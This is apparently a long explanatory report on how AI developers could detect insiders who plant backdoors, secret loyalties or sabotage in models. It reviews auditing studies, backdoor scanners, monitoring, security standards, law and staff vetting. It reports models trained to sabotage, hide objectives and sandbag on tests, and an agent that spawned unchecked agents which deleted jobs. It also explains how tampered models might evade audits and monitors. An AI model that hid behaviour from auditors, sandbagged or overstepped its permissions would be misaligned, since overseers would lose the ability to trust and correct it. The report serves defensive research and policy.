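Ordinary testing means giving the model a set of prompts and checking its answers. If a share *p* of all prompts contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of *n* test prompts does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten thousand test prompts would almost certainly include a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 1,000, but would have only about a 1% chance of including one that occurs in one prompt in a million. A string of characters that the attacker invented might never come up.

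Testers can't try every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 one-token triggers, 10 billion two-token triggers and a million billion three-token triggers. Testers also have to recognise the planted behaviour when they see it, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it writes working code with one subtle flaw.

Backdoors often respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, which makes them easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted a backdoor that responded to various references to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of tests.

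### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic errors in the scores used for reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then had four teams of human auditors investigate the model without telling the auditors its objective.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only query the model. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The game doesn't show that examining a model's internals works better than questioning it, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights.

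AI agents later played the same game. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search engine for the training data and software for interpreting the model's internals. An insider who deleted the poisoned examples after training would deprive auditors of much of this help.

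### Catching an open saboteur

Anthropic also tested a lightweight version of the audit it uses before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were harmless. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

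Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated agent's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this was lost when the agent summarised and averaged thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A company that looks only at the averages could miss evidence of sabotage that its own test had collected.

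The researchers had not trained the saboteur models to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect.

A model might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily audit conversations can be told apart from real ones. Giving the auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code raised the audits' realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but a model could still recognise a test from the remaining differences.

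### Auditors against an active opponent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which one team built models to fool another team. The first team trained two models to sandbag, or perform below their real ability on a test, unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models, some with odd habits that would make them look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

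The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internals. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of a test task restored its full performance. This is useful for removing sandbagging, but it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The tester must also know which task to demonstrate, which is not possible when looking for an unknown backdoor.

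The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, so it gives no reliable success rate. It is still better evidence about insiders than the saboteur audit, because the people who built the models were trying to win. Taylor and colleagues compare these builders to a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators.

### Can questioning reveal a secret loyalty?

Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could detect models' secret loyalty to one politician. Some auditors knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or loyalty. Others also knew what kind of conversation would activate it. Neither group detected the loyalty with any of five questioning techniques. When auditors knew which politician the model served, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others worked less often or not at all.

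An auditor could instead test every plausible beneficiary. Testing 200 political leaders under 50 possible activating conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. A large AI company could probably afford a search of that size, although Lamerton and Roger call even a moderately broad one prohibitively expensive. Guessing the right conditions and interpreting the answers would be harder than paying for the search. When the auditing agent knew both the politician and the condition, it drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of audits, and from the same model without the training in 70%.

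Checking the training data worked better. An AI model rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. But the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, and poison like that in *Phantom Transfer* would be much harder to recognise.

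*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%.

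Tools for examining a model's internals did worse than the best questioning tools. How the researchers had trained the model mattered more than some of the tools did. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from demonstrations rather than descriptions and had received stronger training not to confess. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

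The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so today's best models would probably find more. The benchmark also contains no clean models, and an auditor who always makes ten guesses would accuse even a clean model of something. The 58% therefore doesn't show how often a company could trust an accusation.

### What TrojAI found

In the TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, research teams competed to detect hidden triggers in models that government testers had prepared. The programme covered image recognition and other kinds of AI before large language models. In the final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

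Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when there were other models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's traces were too faint to tell from ordinary variation. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. It takes much more computing, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

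The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a backdoor. A trigger therefore doesn't prove that an insider put it there. A company might need its records of data and code to decide whether to investigate staff or just fix a flaw.

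Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas rather than fixed words. The programme also did not find a way to remove a known backdoor and be certain that nothing remained. Newer scanners have since done better on small language models, though mostly with simple backdoors.

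### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple probes could catch the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while the model processes a prompt. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to train one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the probes' AUROC as above 99%, which means that if a probe compared a prompt about to make the model misbehave with one that was not, it would rank the pair correctly more than 99% of the time.

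The result was encouraging, but finding a backdoor before release remains a problem. A probe detects misbehaviour only when a prompt sets it off, so an auditor still needs a prompt that contains the trigger. Lamerton and Roger add that it is unknown whether probes would work on models trained to deceive auditors.

In the UK game, which was a harder test for probes, one correctly detected deception in a sandbagging model. But probes also raised false alarms on harmless models because of odd habits the opposing team had given them. The auditors struggled to decide what score should count as suspicious and had few ways to check the results. Probes still did better than questioning, but the 2024 figure is a poor guide to how well they would do against an active opponent.

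### The newest scanners

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, needs no prior information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner extracts some of this memorised text and tests pieces of it for signs of a trigger. When a trigger is present, a model tends to focus on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes unusually predictable.

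*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and none of 13 clean ones. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of six models that wrote insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

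In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a backdoor into a model and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned data. In their own method, the auditor trains a model assumed to be clean to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't activate the backdoor, so the copy never learns it. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which their internal activity differs most.

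In the main tests, the auditor had 518 groups of prompts, a few of them close to the triggers. The researchers scored how near the top of the ranking those few groups came, with 1 as a perfect score. For eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. But some group will top the ranking even if a model has no backdoor, so a person must still decide whether it has one.

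Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had neither the training data nor a clean model. Their simplest method tried about 24,000 single tokens to see which caused the behaviour most often. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, and a real auditor's list might not contain it.

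Three more sophisticated searches never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings of text that get a model past its safety rules even though nobody planted them. In one model, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so finding one that did was not evidence of a planted trigger. The researchers could distinguish many jailbreaks from planted triggers by measuring their effects on the model's internals, but no method reliably found every backdoor. TrojAI's preferred approach has the same problem, since working backwards from bad behaviour can lead to a weakness that nobody planted.

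*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The first version of its method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Users would soon stop trusting a scanner with this flaw, because AI companies often change their training methods. After a correction for the size of the weight change, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test. However, the models were small, and the threshold for one model family was set using a single clean model.

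| Test | Planted behaviours found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with automated agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training was allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Lamerton and Roger, questioning without the politician's name | None | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% of runs | Not measured |
| Microsoft, backdoors with a fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
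| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |

The two highest catch rates were for open sabotage and for backdoors in small models. Lamerton and Roger's result also shows that a low false-alarm rate alone says little about whether a test is useful, since a test that never flags any model has no false alarms.

### Would these results hold for a skilled insider?

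Researchers usually make test models by fine-tuning an existing model on one narrow behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this leaves traces in a small part of the model that auditors can read fairly easily. A behaviour that an insider had spread through a long training process might leave fainter traces. Frontier models are also far larger than most of the models in these tests. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's understanding of its situation rather than on particular words.

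An insider who knows the tests and can run the company's audit in private has another advantage, because they can discard any tampered model that the audit catches. If the audit catches 90% of tampered models and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts would resemble one another and so would not be independent. Still, a catch rate measured on models that nobody adapted to the test can be misleading.

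Hiding from a detector can also damage the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their method, and report that the attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the planted behaviour. When Hughes and colleagues tried to hide the side effects that their backdoors had on ordinary prompts, backdoors that made a model obey harmful requests mostly stopped working. Their average success fell from about 39% to 9%, and the largest model in this test lost much of its general ability. Backdoors that made answers hostile in tone often survived. So an insider who knows a test may not be able to beat it, but relying on one test whose details many employees know would be unwise.

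A company investigating its own model has advantages that most of these auditors lacked. Methods like Haselhorst and colleagues' could compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, which is a much closer match than an unrelated public model. The company can also keep some tests secret from the people who train the model. These advantages would not guarantee detection, given the undetectable-backdoor theorem, and no published experiment has yet given both a skilled opponent and a company's auditors everything they would have in reality.

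### Plans A, B and C

The three levels of protection in Tom Davidson's note for Forethought affect what an audit has to accomplish.

| | What the company does | What the auditors have to work with | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Audits the trained model | The model | Little about what users get, because someone could swap the model afterwards |
| Plan B | Also prevents swaps of the weights or system prompt | The model | The auditors found nothing in the model that users get |
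| Plan A | Also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | The model and everything it learned from | The auditors found nothing in that model or its recorded data |

Davidson thinks the research is useful under Plan C mainly as a demonstration. For instance, a working model that secretly passed sensitive information to a foreign state might persuade companies to strengthen their security.

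Plan B depends on auditors finding the behaviour from the model alone. Davidson is particularly worried about loyalties that a password activates, which he considers very hard for audits to catch. He suggests giving the auditors advantages, such as more computing power and the right to make the last changes to the model. They might plant several passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it also learns to ignore the attacker's. Nobody knows whether this would work reliably. Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end and would use it only until a company can adopt Plan A.

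With Plan A, the company can filter the data before training and use a saved copy to guide the audit afterwards. Davidson thinks this gives defenders a strong advantage. The experiments partly support him. The teams that found the hidden objective relied on training data, and an AI monitor found Lamerton and Roger's poisoned examples when questioning the model had failed. In *Phantom Transfer*, however, filters missed most of the poison. If an attacker can keep testing poison against the company's filters, Davidson suggests restricting who knows how the filters work.

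In January 2026, Davidson also wrote that audits based on questioning could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time. Lamerton and Roger's results, published four months later, suggest that this was too optimistic for narrow loyalties. He may still have been right about the broad loyalties that he fears most, because they would give auditors many more chances to notice them. There is no public example to test this on.

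## Can companies find a planted employee, and what must they do about insiders?

Audits can miss a planted behaviour, so a company may try to find the person who planted it. It can check employees' backgrounds, monitor their work, and give them a confidential way to report approaches from foreign intelligence services. But agents have passed government background checks and spied for years afterwards, and a monitor that seems accurate can still flag dozens of innocent people for each agent. Limiting employees' access is more dependable because it works even if nobody knows who the agent is.

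The evidence for all of these measures is thin. Martin and Mercer write that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence and that the field is immature compared with cyber security. Nobody knows how many insiders the checks have missed, so nobody can calculate a catch rate.

### Background checks

An ordinary background check confirms an applicant's identity, education, past jobs and criminal record. It can expose an invented career, although KnowBe4's North Korean hire passed one with a stolen identity. An agent who applies under a real name with a real degree has little to hide except the relationship with a foreign intelligence service. The check also can't identify someone who changes sides years after being hired, as most known insiders did.

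Governments look further into the people they trust with secrets. Investigators examine their finances and foreign contacts, interview people who know them, and sometimes use a polygraph. Cuba had already recruited Ana Montes when the US Defense Intelligence Agency hired her as an analyst in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996, but an interview produced nothing to act on, and the FBI did not arrest her until 2001. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was spying for Moscow. Careful vetting can fail, as these cases show, but how often is unknown because there is no record of the agents it rejected or deterred from applying.

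CTech cites a *Financial Times* report that Google and OpenAI have tightened their screening of new and existing employees. Rescreening existing staff makes sense if most malicious insiders turn against their employer after joining. Neither company has published results of the screening.

Contractors are a weaker point. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms, and outside vendors vetted them. Companies use such feedback in post-training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, describes how workers at data-labelling vendors exploited a platform flaw in April 2026 to get a key to several models, including one that Anthropic had not released to the public. The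 key worked for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Reporting an approach

States often recruit people who already work at a company, so an employee may be the first to know that a foreign intelligence service is interested in it. The approach may look like a consulting offer or an invitation to speak. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online.

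An employee who admits to contact with a foreign intelligence officer can help investigators catch that officer. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in China and later asked him for technical information. The FBI learned of the contact, and the engineer then helped investigators lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. A US court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. The case shows what a company could gain from a channel for reporting such contact, but the engineer cooperated only after the FBI had confronted him, so it doesn't show that a channel would have worked.

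*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies tell regulators whether they have confidential channels for employees who think someone is targeting them, and whether they train staff to recognise coercion. Confidentiality matters most to employees under the greatest pressure. Someone whose parents live under the government making the threats may stay silent if they could lose their job or visa for reporting them. These channels help only against recruitment and coercion, because a planted agent won't use them.

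### Limits on access and activity monitoring

Limiting access means giving each person only the permissions their work requires, and only for as long as they need them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission a person can use at any time without asking. A planted employee who lacks it has to request access, which creates a record and gives a colleague a chance to refuse.

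Some people still need to change the data, code and weights to train a model. A company relies on monitoring these people. It logs which files they open and change, and uses software to look for departures from their usual pattern.

AI can read far more of these logs than people can. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes an AI supervisor that checks the work of the company's coding agents. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor examined at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands. It caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks in a test. It is meant to catch harmful actions by AI, but it might also detect an insider who used an agent to tamper with training.

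By August Anthropic had several monitors, which covered every output in one category of internal use but only 0.02% in the least-watched category, according to the commentary on the August report. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models came from a category sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor samples actions independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of sampling at least one of an insider's 100 suspicious actions (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. A staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

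In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of very sensitive machines. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic thinks it was an accident but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. An insider's tampering might not delete anything, so staff might have no such sign that something was wrong.

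Companies also fail to notice faults in the training process. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that it had misconfigured filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data. The fault went unnoticed for several generations of models. Nobody has suggested that it was deliberate, but a saboteur's change to the same filters could presumably have gone unnoticed for as long.

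### How many innocent people would a monitor flag?

As an invented example, suppose a company has 5,000 staff, two of whom are agents of a foreign state. A monitor flags 80% of agents and 1% of everyone else. On average, it flags 1.6 agents and about 50 innocent people (1% of 4,998). Only about 3% of the people it flags are agents, even though it wrongly flags just 1% of innocent staff.

For half of the flagged people to be agents, the monitor could flag only about one in 3,100 innocent people. Repeating the check would flag more of them. If the monitor runs every month and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who work at night or move between projects.

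The US National Research Council did a similar calculation for polygraphs in 2003. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a fairly accurate test. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

A company can improve these odds by monitoring only the employees who can change training data, code or weights, since an agent needs that access to tamper with a model. Suppose there are 300 such employees, including both agents. The same monitor would flag about three innocent people, and 35% of the people it flagged would be agents. Giving fewer people this access therefore makes monitoring more useful, and it also limits what an agent can do. The narrower check would miss an agent elsewhere in the company who only steals documents.

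A second, independent check also helps. If it had the same error rates as the first, an average of 1.3 agents and 0.5 innocent people would fail both. But it would clear some agents whom the first check had caught, raising each agent's chance of escaping from 20% to 36%. Real checks are seldom independent, because the same unusual habits can trigger both.

Anthropic's AI supervisor raised about 10,000 alarms a week in early 2026. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts a week. In August the company admitted that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty reinforcement-learning tasks, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its main training mix that spring. A task that an insider had deliberately made faulty would have been mixed in with many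 honest mistakes.

An alarm therefore justifies reviewing what someone did, but not treating them as a spy. A company can quickly check whether an edit was justified without accusing anyone. Suspending 50 people to find one or two agents would do serious harm, and the rest of the staff would learn to avoid anything that looks unusual.

### What AI companies claim

Anthropic applies its ASL-3 security standard to its most capable models, but its February report excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard is meant to stop. Anthropic defines them as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. That includes ordinary research engineers, so the exclusion covers many of the people best placed to tamper with a training run.

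Anthropic has narrowed its promise over time. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post, quotes an earlier version of the policy that promised protection against employees in general but not against "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic also excluded employees with access to systems that process weights.

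According to the security blogger's commentary, the August 2026 report still leaves sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop them. Anthropic does have defences against its own staff, though it does not claim they would be enough against sophisticated insiders. Its security monitoring is partly meant to catch malicious employees, and an AI model checks whether code changes match their stated purpose.

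Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also sets out a much more ambitious longer-term aim. It recommends that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, developers should be able to show that even insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation covers unauthorised changes to models and applies to everyone up to the chief executive. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had reached this capability threshold, based on what it expects from future models. But it says the recommendation is for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone.

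Anthropic does plan, by itself, to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. Its safety roadmap calls this goal "eyes on everything" and sets a target date of 1 January 2027. One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders have not manipulated training. In August, monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive machines.

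OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less about which insiders they could stop. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes someone close to the security team as saying the company had been "aggressively" expanding its security staff and practices. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels of protection based on its models' capabilities, using a RAND scale that concerns theft. None of this shows how often either company has caught anyone.

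### Does a standard written against theft cover tampering?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels that are the closest thing the industry has to a common security scale. Each level describes which attackers a company could probably keep from stealing its weights.

| RAND level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
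| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats. It recommends that companies set up insider-threat programmes and reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. But the study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and leaves out the integrity of the model and training data. It excludes training data partly because companies often scrape it from public sources or buy it, and so have less control over it. That is a sensible reason to exclude the data from a study of theft, but weaker control also makes the data attractive to someone who wants to tamper with it.

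The controls that Anthropic lists in its February report show how much carries over from one problem to the other.

| Control | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on tampering by someone with legitimate access |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows the copying of very large files and makes it easier to notice | None, because nothing has to leave |
| Second person approves access to weights | Makes it harder to act alone | Hinders direct edits, but not changes to data or training code |
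| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Blocks malicious programs | Little, because the tools for the job are enough |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | May show unusual copying | May show unusual edits, if the company also logs changes to data and code |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) likewise describes its security standard as aiming to keep others from obtaining the weights. The company's newer policy mentions both theft and modification, then suggests security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. A company could meet that level and still let one person alter a training dataset. To cover tampering, a standard would also have to require companies to check data, training code and graders, and to prove that the released model is the approved one.

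### Duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta refused. Its security appendix requires signatories to protect against insider threats. It lists measures such as background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Signatories can use other measures if these achieve the same goal, but they must describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office.

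California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a company with a weak one can comply by following it. The laws' wording covers a direct edit to an unreleased checkpoint, but it is less clear whether it covers poisoned data, which changes the weights through an authorised training run.

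| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies to companies that sign | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Duty concerning insiders | Protect against insider threats | Publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights | Much the same as in California |
| Minimum measures | Yes, or equivalent ones | None | None |
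| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

California might not require a company to report tampering that it discovers before release. California's SB 53 counts an unauthorised change to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Regulators could therefore miss the attempts that other companies would learn the most from.

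The guide recommends that companies go beyond the legal minimum and tell regulators how they vet staff for high-risk roles and how many people they have flagged. It suggests sending this information confidentially, because a published list of controls could help a malicious insider. The drawback is that the public then has to trust the regulator to recognise a weak programme.

### Would tampering by an authorised employee be a crime?

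US law probably covers deliberate tampering, but no publicly known case has tested whether it covers tampering with a model's weights. The main computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who exceed their authorised access to obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file does not break that rule by opening it for a bad reason. An engineer who is allowed to view the company's data filters might therefore not break the rule by studying them for a foreign state.

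The law is different for an insider who changes something. The same Act forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data or a program. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, who had deleted files and disabled systems before leaving his IT job. He argued that his job allowed him to delete files, but the court ruled that this did not authorise the damage he did.

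Davis Lu's case is closer to a backdoor. Lu, a software developer, hid code in his employer's network that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. The code locked them out in September 2019. A court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in August 2025.

Making a model secretly favour a foreign state would probably count as damage because the definition refers to integrity, although a defence lawyer could argue that the model still works. Intent would be harder to prove, because false ratings and faulty graders can be honest mistakes. Prosecutors would need messages, payments or a suspicious pattern to show that they were deliberate.

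The law that prosecutors used against Ding also applies to someone who alters or destroys a trade secret without authorisation, and the weights of a closed model would probably count as a trade secret. For economic espionage, prosecutors would again have to prove the intent they failed to prove in Ding's case. They could instead charge someone who takes orders from a foreign government with acting as its unregistered agent, as they did with Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter. That charge requires proof of the relationship but not of any damage to a model. None of these laws deters an agent who expects to be abroad before anyone notices.

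### Should governments vet AI company staff?

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a hidden recorder reopened an argument about who should work at AI companies. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes coverage of the reaction from the *Washington Post*, CNBC and others. The US Director of National Intelligence said companies needed to be wary of both commercial and state espionage. An unnamed former CIA official thought the case was probably "the tip of the iceberg". The arrest is weak evidence for either remark because the charges do not allege espionage for a state.

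A better argument for government vetting, which does not depend on this case, is that a company cannot see what intelligence services know about an applicant's contacts. Twitter reportedly learned about its Saudi recruits from Western intelligence officials, not from its own checks. A government could check the names of people in sensitive roles against its files and warn the company. It also has its own interest in vetting, because its agencies use the models. Anthropic requires everyone who uses Claude Gov, its version for national security work, to have at least a Secret clearance. But Claude Gov is a further-trained version of a commercial model, so someone who tampered with the commercial model could affect the government's version without applying for a clearance.

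#### Suspicion by nationality

After the arrest, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft".

Nationality is a very poor way to identify an agent. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 5,000 staff come from countries that worry the government, and the only two foreign agents at the company are among them. A rule excluding all 1,000 would remove 998 innocent people. It would also fail whenever a foreign state recruited a citizen, as Saudi Arabia did with Abouammo. States would probably respond to the rule by recruiting more citizens.

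Some governments put pressure on their nationals abroad by threatening relatives at home, and supporters of stricter hiring can argue that ignoring this would be careless. The pressure is a reason to ask about particular contacts, debts and threats, all of which citizens can have too. US law also generally forbids employers to reject refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship.

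#### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice has already tried focusing on one country. In November 2018 it launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage, but many of the cases involved academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or positions. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by then. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT.

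The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. Defenders can also point to real spies among the cases, including Xu Yanjun. The low conviction rate partly reflects cases that were still open.

Nobody goes to prison for failing vetting, so a mistake there is less severe than one in a prosecution, but it is also harder to correct. Hu could answer the evidence against him in court, whereas an applicant who fails a secret check may never learn why. A fair system would need to give people reasons where possible and let them appeal to someone independent.

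#### Lost talent

Fear can drive away people whom no one has accused. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, published by Xie and colleagues in 2023, about 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving never do.

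A citizens-only hiring rule would prevent American AI companies from employing many of the top researchers. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. She called foreign staff a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster path to citizenship for them, though OpenAI has an interest in hiring whomever it wants. Researchers whom American companies turned away could also take their knowledge to a rival state. Supporters of vetting can answer that checks on individuals need not exclude foreigners, but the existing clearance system mostly does, so a government would have to design something new.

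#### Whistleblowers and political pressure

Monitoring for disloyal employees may also flag honest ones who are preparing a complaint, because both might copy documents, contact outsiders and search files unrelated to their usual work. This matters especially for tampering, because an employee who speaks up may be the only check on an executive who orders a secret change to a model. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A company that monitors everything would have to hide activity on that channel from its managers, or few employees would believe it was anonymous.

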